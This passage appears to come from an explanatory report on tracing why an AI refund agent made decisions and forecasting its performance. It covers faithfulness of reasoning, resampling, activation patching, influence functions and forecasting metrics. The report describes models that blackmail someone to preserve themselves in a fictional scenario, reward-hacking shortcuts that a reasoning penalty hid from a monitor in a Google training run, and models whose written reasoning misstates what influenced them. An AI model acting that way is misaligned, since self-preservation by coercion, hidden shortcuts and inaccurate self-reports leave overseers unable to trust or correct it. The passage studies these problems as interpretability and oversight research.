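A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list what influenced them. Either way, a retailer that stores only the final answers would lose most of this evidence.

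The main weakness of hint tests is that researchers have to know which influence to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes ways to find unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. One is to ask a model whether X is greater than Y, and then whether Y is greater than X. If the model answers yes both times and gives plausible reasons, at least one set of reasons is wrong.

In the refund case, the engineer already suspects that the customer's remark influenced the model. She can send the request 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If the model pays 480 euros much more often with the remark but never mentions it in its reasoning, she knows that the remark affects the decision and that the reasoning is incomplete.

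### Resampling the reasoning

To find out which sentences of the reasoning affected the answer, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, regenerate the text from each sentence onwards:

1. They delete a sentence and everything after it, then let the model finish 100 times.
2. They discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
3. They let the model finish another 100 times with the original sentence in place.
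4. They compare the two sets of final answers.

importance = Σ_a p(a) × ln( p(a) / q(a) )

Here p(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence is removed, and q(a) is the share when the sentence is kept. If the two shares are the same for every answer, the importance is zero. Suppose the model answers 480 euros in 90 per cent of continuations that keep the sentence about a faulty camera, and 320 euros in the rest. Without the sentence, it gives each answer half the time. The importance is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

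In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four to get 20, which overlooks a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal first, which led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the conversion.

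Across 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems, sentences in which the model made or reconsidered a plan tended to matter more than sentences in which it calculated. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so testing every sentence of one solution takes roughly 14,400 continuations and 30 million tokens. That is a lot of computation to investigate one refund, but the engineer could test only the few sentences she suspects.

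Models often return to a deleted idea a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore delete the idea repeatedly until the model stops returning to it. They applied this method to a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to preserve themselves. The reasoning contained sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take as the motive. Removing such sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail (an importance of about 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

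The same researchers found that handwritten insertions are a poor test, because models often ignored or quickly overrode a sentence that someone else had written. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail entirely.

They also studied how a hint can influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. For 40 questions, they took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint it never mentioned. They then gave the same model increasingly long openings of that reasoning, without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the openings got longer, and the increase was usually gradual. Hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30 per cent less often, a sign that they reconsidered less. The shop assistant's promise could also have come from many small choices, in which case no single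 sentence of its reasoning would explain the refund.

### Reading is a poor substitute for testing

Resampling takes a lot of computation, so it would help if readers could pick out the important steps themselves. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested this by generating 50 continuations from every step and measuring how each step changed the chance of reaching the original final answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in sentences that look almost equally important. The chance did not change the first time, but the second time the model found a sign error and the chance rose from 52 to 94 per cent.

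Only 1.8 per cent of the steps in the main test had a clear effect. Language models asked to find these steps did better than chance, but the best reached only about a ninth of the highest score possible given the measurement noise. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on wrong answers but only 10 to 20 per cent on correct ones, so the text seems to contain little information about which steps led to success.

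Du and colleagues also added an expert's supposed opinion to questions about who was in the wrong in a dispute. The share of a small model's responses with at least one reasoning step that clearly affected the answer fell from 58 to 15 per cent. In most cases the opinion had apparently settled the answer before the reasoning began.

As with whole steps of a run, a sentence with no measured effect may still be necessary, because the model may write it again every time it is removed.

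Despite these problems, many researchers assume that a model's written reasoning is faithful. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers that use chain of thought, and 21.7 per cent relied on this assumption, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

### A training incident at Google

Developers can make a model's written reasoning less informative by training on it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (satisfying the automatic grader without properly doing the task) to the model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

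*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61 per cent drop was in how often terms related to shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such terms would therefore have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

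The run was small and not part of any production model. At the end, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have caught most of them. But an auditor could not have assumed that the model had behaved properly whenever its reasoning mentioned no shortcut. Google uses the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anyone who relies on a model's reasoning as evidence should ask the provider whether it penalised that reasoning during training.

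### Activation patching

An engineer with access to the model's weights can look for influences that never appear in the text. Activation patching copies some of the numbers inside the network from one run into another. It grew out of causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to find where GPT models recall facts. Their method uses three runs:

1. **Clean run.** The model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle". The software saves the activations at every layer and token.
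2. **Corrupted run.** The software adds random noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. **Restored run.** The software repeats the corrupted run but puts back one of the saved activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carries information the answer depends on.

A common way to express the result is:

share recovered = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

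Here p is the probability of the correct answer in each run. In the refund example, the corrupted prompt could contain the shop assistant's promise, and the clean prompt could replace it with a neutral sentence of the same length. Suppose the model gives the correct answer, 320 euros, a probability of 0.9 in the clean run and 0.1 in the corrupted run. The engineer then copies the activations for that sentence at layer 12 from the clean run into the corrupted run, and the probability rises to 0.7. The share recovered is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75 per cent. Repeating this for other layers and tokens shows where the promise affects the answer. With 36 layers and 3,000 tokens there are 108,000 places to test, so engineers usually patch groups of tokens or use faster approximations.

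In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used patching to test whether a model's written reasoning steps cause its final answer. They gave models puzzles about invented words, in which the result of each lookup is the starting point for the next. For each step, they prepared a second version of the puzzle where that step had a different result. They then copied the activations for the different result into the original run, at the tokens where the model had stated the step. They counted the step as a cause only if the final answer changed to exactly the one the new result implied.

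With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, this happened in 76.9 per cent of tests, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers patched a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt itself, which sets a practical upper limit, worked in 83 per cent. So this model mostly uses the steps it writes. The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so much less on long puzzles, with its rate falling from 68 per cent with two lookups to 30 per cent with six.

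Editing the written step changed Qwen3-4B's answer in 88.2 per cent of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, because the model may be rereading an altered transcript. Some of the gap between the text-editing and patching results could also come from the patch, which changes the activations at one layer while earlier layers still hold the original word.

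Finding a related concept inside the model is weaker evidence than patching. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the internal concepts a model uses when it reasons with those it uses when it answers directly, and found that overlap was not a reliable sign of faithfulness. Their causal test removes the shared concepts and measures how far the probability of the answer falls.

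### Attribution graphs

Patching can locate an influence without showing what the activations there represent. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this with attribution graphs. They train a substitute for parts of the network, made of "features", units that each respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular city or numbers close to 60. For a given prompt, the software calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, then removes the weak links to leave a graph small enough to read. The researchers then suppress some features in the original model to check whether the output changes as expected from the graph.

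Barez and colleagues discuss two of the resulting findings. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding numbers near 36 and 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying digits. In the other case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The written solution seemed to derive 4 step by step, but the graph showed that the model had started from the hint and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce 4.

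For the refund, a graph might give the engineer useful evidence by showing that the promise led to "full refund" and only then to "faulty". But Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph also describes the substitute, which can differ from the model. It is also unclear whether such tools improve on simpler experiments. *Would this change your answer?* judges explanations by altering prompts and observing what the model does. It found no benefit from interpretability tools in tests on Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on.

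### Circuits that depend on the analyst

Researchers also look for circuits, sets of connections inside a model that together produce some behaviour. If a company gives a regulator a circuit as its explanation, a second analyst should be able to find a similar one. Mahale tested this in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), using GPT-2 small and a standard task in which the model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

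An analyst looking for a circuit has to choose how to switch off a connection, how to measure success and how large a circuit to keep, among other things. Mahale varied seven such choices, using only options from published software, and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a simple claim about whether the behaviour came from the early, middle or late layers, and from few or many components.

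flip rate = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of combinations that led to claim c, and N is the total number of combinations. The flip rate, which is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different claims, was 73.2 per cent. Pairs of analysts in a group of ten would disagree about as often if four analysts made one claim, three another and three a third. The most common claim, that many components in the early layers produced the behaviour, came from 41.1 per cent of combinations. The next most common, that a few components in the late layers produced it, came from 28.5 per cent.

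Mahale found that holding the measure of success fixed lowered the flip rate more than fixing any other single choice, but the rate was still 59.4 per cent. It fell to 27.1 per cent when he compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim. Even at that rate, two analysts would often disagree about which part of the model was responsible.

The circuits succeeded and failed on the same sentences barely more often than by chance (0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If they were different descriptions of one mechanism, their successes and failures should have matched. Still, claims based on random circuits of the same size flipped more often, so the circuits weren't meaningless.

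The 73.2 per cent figure gives every combination equal weight, but analysts tend to follow a few conventions and would probably agree more often. About half of the circuits came from one measure of success, because the others often produced none. GPT-2 small is also a tiny model from 2019. Mahale has planned a test on a second model but has not yet run it.

Mahale proposes that anyone who files a circuit as evidence should list the defensible ways to run the analysis and report what share of them lead to the same claim. If a regulator required 80 per cent, the claims in his study would fall far short. If the regulator instead prescribed every setting, analysts would agree, but this would not show that the settings were right. He notes that replaying whole steps of a run involves the same kind of choice about how to intervene.

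### Influence functions

The model may also have learned from other shops' websites that customers usually get all their money back. The direct way to find out whether a particular page contributed is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive for a large model. In 2017, Koh and Liang adapted a shortcut from statistics, the influence function, to modern machine learning:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

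Here z is the training document, q is the output being investigated and n is the number of training documents. L is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss would change if each model weight changed slightly. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means that removing z would make the output less likely, so z supported it.

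Suppose a model has only one weight, which is its prediction for every refund. Trained on four past refunds of 60, 60, 60 and 100 euros, it predicts their average, 70. With half the squared error as the loss, H is 1 and the gradient for the 100-euro refund is 70 − 100 = −30. The formula estimates that removing this refund would change the weight by H⁻¹∇L(z)/n, or −30/4 = −7.5, giving a new prediction of 62.5 euros. Retraining on the other three refunds gives 60. The estimate's error shrinks as the number of examples grows.

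For a model with eight billion weights, H would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document they consider. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, but they examined only part of the training data. In work published in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues searched a complete collection of 160 billion tokens for a model with eight billion weights, though commercial models learn from far more text.

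Even an exact calculation would only approximate the effect of retraining. The formula assumes that training reached the lowest point of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of large language models. It also measures the effect of removing only one document at a time. If 10,000 websites promise full refunds, removing any one of them changes the answer almost not at all, although together they may explain it.

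### Matching the text

Searching the training data for the words in an output takes less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, it finds the longest passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) explains that the tool searches a suffix array, a list of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Because the list is sorted, the tool can find a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary, by repeatedly halving the range left to search, which takes about 42 halvings for four trillion tokens.

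Exact matching fails when the wording changes. Renaming the variables in `refund = price * 2 / 3` to get `amount = cost * 2 / 3` doesn't change what the code does, but it breaks the long match into short pieces that occur in many other programs. The same paper reports a test of this with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace fell 30 to 45 points behind a competing method on a 100-point measure of how highly each tool ranked the true source. It did better on seven-token passages, which seldom contained a renamed variable.

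Even a perfect match would not show that a document influenced the answer. The sentence "You are entitled to a full refund" must appear on thousands of websites, so the model might have produced it without seeing any particular one. An agent can also copy a sentence from its context, as the first refund agent could have done with last year's policy. A document can also influence an answer without sharing any of its wording. Examples of shop staff keeping colleagues' promises might make the model more generous, even if none of them mentions a camera.

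Chang and colleagues measured this difference by tracing facts to their training data. Their gradient method was better than ordinary text search at finding passages that made the model more likely to state a fact, but worse at finding passages that contained the fact. Some influential passages did not contain the fact and only made a certain kind of answer or a common name more likely. The two methods agreed more closely for larger models with more training data.

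### What each method needs and supports

| Method | Access needed | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | The full reasoning text | The model wrote this before answering |
| Planting or removing a hint | Repeated calls, and the reasoning text | This part of the prompt changes the answers, and the model does or doesn't acknowledge it |
| Resampling sentences | A way to restart the model from partly written reasoning, and many calls | This sentence makes certain answers more likely |
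| Activation patching | Weights and activations | Information at this place in the network affects this answer, compared with a stated alternative |
| Attribution graph | Weights, activations and a trained substitute | The model may have used this mechanism, if interventions on the original model confirm it |
| Influence function | Weights, training data and a great deal of computing | Removing this document would probably make the answer more or less likely |
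| Text matching | Indexed training data, but no weights | These words appear in this document |

A retailer that rents its model can usually change the prompt and repeat the call, but some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, and few disclose weights or training data. In the case of the second camera, if the 480-euro refunds disappear when the engineer removes the shop assistant's promise from the prompt, the retailer still knows enough to keep customers' claims about promises out of the calculation. It would need the provider's help to find out how the promise affected the model's internal processing, or why training left the model susceptible to it.

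## Forecasting performance on tasks not yet tried

After explaining the two camera refunds, the retailer must still decide which of tomorrow's requests the agent can handle without a clerk. Past errors are only a partial guide, because customers will return different products and describe them differently.

### What a forecast has to state

To be testable, a forecast must be more specific than "the agent is 95 per cent accurate". It must identify the system, including the model version, the prompts, the tools and the documents it searches. It must also define the population of tasks, such as all written refund requests that arrive in January, and give a probability of success for each task or for the whole group. It must come with a score on held-out cases, which nobody used to build the forecasting method.

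Suppose two forecasters predict whether the agent will pay the right amount on five requests. One considers each request separately. The other always gives the agent's average success rate, here 60 per cent.

| Request | Refund | Item-level forecast | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unopened kettle | Right | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Unopened shoes | Right | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Opened headphones | Wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
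| Toaster bought with a voucher | Right | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Opened camera, with a promise from staff | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Here p_i is the forecast, and y_i is 1 for a right refund and 0 for a wrong one. The item-level forecasts score (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.04)/5 = 0.14, and the average forecast scores 0.24.

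AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the forecaster ranks the cases. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Pairing each right refund in the table with each wrong one gives six pairs. The item-level forecaster ranks five of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. The average forecaster gives every request the same score, and ties count as half, so its AUROC is 0.5, which is what random scores would give on average.

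Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the success rates, so that about 80 per cent of the requests with a forecast of 0.8 succeed. Five requests are too few to check this. With more, an analyst can group similar forecasts and measure the gap between each group's average forecast and its success rate. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. If 84 of 100 requests succeed at a forecast of 0.9, and 54 of 100 at 0.5, the gaps are 6 and 4 percentage points and the expected calibration error is 5 percentage points.

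A forecaster can do well on one measure and badly on another. Halving all the item-level forecasts would leave the AUROC at 0.83, because their order stays the same, but the Brier score would rise to 0.265, worse than the average forecast's score. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) separates the Brier score into calibration error and resolution, which is how well the forecasts distinguish successes from failures. On these five requests, the average forecast has no calibration error but also no resolution.

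### Scaling laws

Developers make some forecasts before a model exists. They train a series of small models, measure the loss of each and fit a scaling law, often of this form:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became. If α were 0.05, increasing C tenfold would reduce the loss above E by about 11 per cent.

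Task scores follow computing power less reliably than loss does. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, attribute this partly to differences in training data, model design and the further training that developers do after the main run. Among models without that further training, some scored lower than others that had used less computing. The paper therefore forecasts how high the best finished models will score, using an S-shaped curve:

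q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the logarithm of C, and the other letters are constants, which the researchers chose so that 98 per cent of models should score at or below the curve. At 10^24 operations, the curve reaches 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems.

They then fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next, using six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. The share of models below the curve missed its target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a fixed limit that ignored computing power. The curves were stable on four benchmarks, less stable on IFEval and least stable on MATH Lvl 5.

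The 2.2 per cent is the error in the share of models above the curve, not in a model's score. That share should be only 2 per cent, so a miss of 2.2 points upwards would more than double it. The tests covered only amounts of computing that the earlier models had already used, so they provide no evidence about a model larger than any before it. A separate analysis estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters could reach 3 per cent on MATH Lvl 5 at the start of the period covered by the data and 94 per cent at the end. A forecast based on size alone would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

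### From averages to single cases

Even with a perfect forecast of a benchmark score, the retailer would not know whether to trust the agent with a particular camera. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. Used as a forecast, that score gives an easy problem and a very hard one the same chance of success, and it may not carry over to another competition.

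The usual reply is item-level prediction with an assessor, a separate model that learns from a system's past test results. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, write it as:

R̂(r | π, μ) ≈ Pr(R(π, μ) = r)

Here π describes the system, μ describes the task and r is the score. The retailer could train an assessor on several thousand refunds that clerks have checked, using facts such as the type of product, whether the customer opened it and whether she mentions a promise. Tešić and colleagues warn that what an assessor learns depends on the mix of tasks in its training data. If most of the opened goods were cameras, the assessor might link the risk to cameras rather than to opened goods, and fail to flag opened headphones.

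Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this by describing tasks in more general terms. They wrote scales for 18 demands, including logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and picking out relevant information. A language model applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, rating each demand from 0 to 5 or above. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities form a capability profile. In a simplified example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile can be used to predict failure and explain it, since the second demand (4) exceeds the second ability (2).

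The researchers made the forecasts with an assessor trained on the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard it was to guess the answer. They compared it with two others, one based on a numerical summary of the question's words and one made by fine-tuning a language model on the full question. The table gives AUROC, with calibration error in percentage points in brackets. The figures are averages over 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

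| Assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (1.1) | 0.81 (2.2) | 0.75 (3.7) |
| Summary of the words | 0.81 (3.2) | 0.74 (4.7) | 0.48 (11.4) |
| Full question | 0.84 (4.3) | 0.79 (7.5) | 0.69 (12.1) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings were no better at ranking questions than the fine-tuned model, although training on them took four seconds instead of 300 hours. They had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word summary did worse than chance. A retailer that tests an assessor only on the kinds of request it was trained on could therefore easily pick one that fails when the shop starts selling new products.

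These results come from the 2025 preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in April 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports about 88 per cent accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. That figure may be an AUROC, since the preprint gives AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for these two models on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.82.

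The drop was larger for reasoning models. The AUROC for o1, the strongest model tested, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the same questions would be even less informative about them.

### Propensities

Capability scales assume that more is always better, but the second camera refund went wrong because the agent was too ready to accept a customer's claim. An agent that never accepted customers' claims would refuse legitimate refunds. Tendencies of this kind are called propensities, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, model them with an ideal band for each task:

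P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b_low)) × σ(a(b_high − θ))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), θ is the system's propensity, and b_low and b_high are the edges of the band. The constant a sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the edges, and A makes that probability 1 in the middle. In one of the paper's examples, a system can choose 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars or a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The second option has the highest average payoff, 15 dollars. A very cautious system would take the 10 dollars, and a reckless one would gamble on the 500.

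The researchers added ratings for three propensities to the 18 capability ratings and tested 12 models. On benchmarks outside the assessor's training data, AUROC rose by 0.019 on average and improved for ten of the models. On benchmarks in its training data, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. Both gains are small, but none of the benchmarks was designed to test a propensity, and customers who quote promises might expose one more often than these benchmarks do.

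System prompts that told the models to be more or less cautious, for instance, usually shifted the measured propensity as intended. So if the retailer adds "be generous to loyal customers" to its prompt, it needs to test its forecasts again, even though the model has not changed.

### Matching profiles to jobs

Benchmark questions are unlike most office work, and few employers have a large set of graded tasks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, instead asked 410 employees what their work requires. Each chose five important activities and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five mental capabilities that mattered most. The researchers measured the capabilities of six AI systems on about 19,500 benchmark questions and combined the two:

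suitability = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θ_K^w_K

Each θ is a capability level, and each w is that capability's share of the points. A system with levels of 16 and 4 on two equally weighted capabilities scores √(16 × 4) = 8.

This score compares systems and activities but is not a probability of success. The retailer might use it to decide to try the agent on order queries before complaints, but can't use it to forecast how many complaints the agent would get wrong. Prunty and colleagues recommend it for choosing what to pilot. They had to drop prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later, because the two language models that rated the questions did not agree on how much of it each question required. An agent with a long list of jobs would rely heavily on that ability.

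### Estimates before any graded answer

All the methods for single cases need test results from the system. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, tried to do without them. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, some public facts about it and a few sample questions from a benchmark, and asked what share of the questions the system would answer correctly. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, the estimates explained between 50 and 89 per cent of the true differences in accuracy:

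share explained = 1 − Var(e) / (r × Var(a))

Here a is the true accuracy, e is the error after subtracting the average error, and r corrects for the limited number of questions. If the standard deviation were 20 points for accuracies and 10 points for errors, the share would be about 75 per cent. Because the formula removes the average error, estimates that were 20 points too high for every system would still score 100 per cent. The share therefore measures how well the estimates predict the order of the systems and the gaps between them, not their actual accuracy.

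Shan and colleagues measured accuracy separately, as the number of graded answers from the system needed to give an equally good estimate. This number was four in one set of 277 cases and eight in another set of 400. The first figure is uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 10. In trial runs of a forecasting competition, the estimates gave a Brier score of 0.199 before the first graded answer, compared with 0.250 for always guessing 50 per cent.

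Their program gives the estimate the same weight as four real answers and updates it as real answers arrive. Suppose Claude estimates 80 per cent. As a precaution, the program first moves this towards 50 per cent, to 72.5 per cent. If the system then gets three of its first six answers right, the new estimate is (3 + 4 × 0.725)/(6 + 4), or 59 per cent. After about seven real answers, the starting estimate makes almost no difference.

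The method depends on recognising the system. In a smaller sample, the typical error was 14 points when the prompt identified the system and 21 when it did not, close to the 22 points from always guessing 50 per cent. All seven benchmarks and their systems were also older than Claude's training cutoff. On eight benchmarks released later, without sample questions, ranking systems by the estimates put only 2 percentage points more pairs in the right order than ranking them by release date (90 per cent interval −1 to +6). The retailer's private agent has no public reputation, so a clerk would probably learn more about it by checking eight refunds than from such an estimate.

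Language models can also estimate from a description how hard a benchmark will be. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (Park, Mendes and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 predicted the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o from such descriptions. Its average error on results reported in 2025 was 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the mean. It was better at judging which of two subsets of a benchmark would be harder, so such forecasts are more useful for deciding what to test first than for replacing the test.

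### New models and long runs

A new model has no past results on which to train an assessor. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes an estimator trained on the answers of several models and applied to thirteen others. Training on several models instead of one raised AUROC by 0.12 to 0.21. However, the estimator takes the finished answer as input, so it does not forecast success before the model attempts the task. A retailer could use a tool like this after the calculation and before the payment.

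Agents are harder to forecast because their success also depends on the software around the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied coding agents with item response theory, a method from educational testing:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools and prompts, and β is the task's difficulty. With a model ability of 1.0 and a scaffold ability of 0.5, an agent has a 67 per cent chance of solving a task of difficulty 0.8 and a 27 per cent chance of solving one of difficulty 2.5. To forecast performance on a task that no agent has tried, the researchers predict β from the task's description, code, tests and a correct solution.

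| What was new | AUROC | Simple average | Model fitted to all the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of a known model and scaffold | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.84 to 0.85 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Tasks from a known benchmark | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.73 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| A whole benchmark | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.57 to 0.64 | 0.91 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, since other agents had already attempted the tasks. The method cannot handle a model or scaffold that is missing from its data. It also uses information, including correct solutions, that a benchmark designer has but an employer usually lacks for future work. When the researchers used only the task description, AUROC on new tasks was between 0.71 and 0.79.

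Ge and colleagues predict whether a whole run succeeds, which is more reliable than multiplying forecasts for its steps. If each of 50 steps had a 99 per cent chance of success and one failure ruined the run, the run would succeed 61 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, it would succeed 36 per cent of the time, so a calibration error of one point per step produces a large error for the run. Multiplication is even less reliable for real agents, which recover from some mistakes and repeat others. The study covered only coding tasks and left out agents that use several models, so its results are weak evidence about long runs of office work.

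### A forecast for the refund agent

The retailer would do best to build an assessor from its own records. Clerks could check 3,000 randomly chosen refunds, and the retailer could then train the assessor on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. Leaving each product type out of the training data in turn would show how well the forecasts carry over to new types. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, recommends scoring forecasts repeatedly, breaking the results down by group and checking the forecasts after conditions change sharply, which for the retailer would include a new refund policy or model version.

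It should also compare every score with the score from always forecasting the average success rate. If the agent overpays two refunds in every hundred, always forecasting a 98 per cent chance of success gives a Brier score of 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. That forecast cannot identify risky requests, even though its score looks excellent beside those in the competition. An assessor that scored 0.0176 would be about 10 per cent better.

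Even a modestly accurate assessor could save clerks a lot of checking. Suppose the 1,000 requests it rated riskiest, out of a day's 10,000, contained half of the 200 overpayments. Clerks would catch 100 overpayments by checking those requests, compared with about 20 by checking 1,000 at random. But if an error happened only once in 10,000 refunds, the 3,000 checked refunds would probably contain no examples for the assessor to learn from.

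## Estimating how often rare failures will occur

Suppose the retailer fears something worse than an overpayment, such as a letter that gives one customer another customer's home address. Clerks read 3,000 of the agent's letters, picked at random, and find no such mistake. There could still be a surprising number of these mistakes in the letters they didn't read.

### The rule of three

If the agent makes this mistake at a rate p and the letters are independent, the chance of n clean letters in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

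(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean letters, the bound is 0.1 per cent.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible at 10,000 runs a day | At 100,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day | 100 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day | 10 a day |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every 100 days | 1 every 10 days |

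At 10,000 refunds a day, the retailer's agent could be leaking ten addresses a day. To be confident that the rate is below one in a million, the retailer would need to check three million letters and find no leaks. The agent would take 300 days to write that many, and a clerk who spent two minutes on each would take 100,000 hours to read them.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. A single leak among the 3,000 letters would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent. The bound also assumes that the clerks notice every leak. If they catch only 80 per cent of leaks and find none, the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent.

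Repeated tests of the same requests are not independent. Sending 300 requests ten times each gives less information than sending 3,000 different ones.

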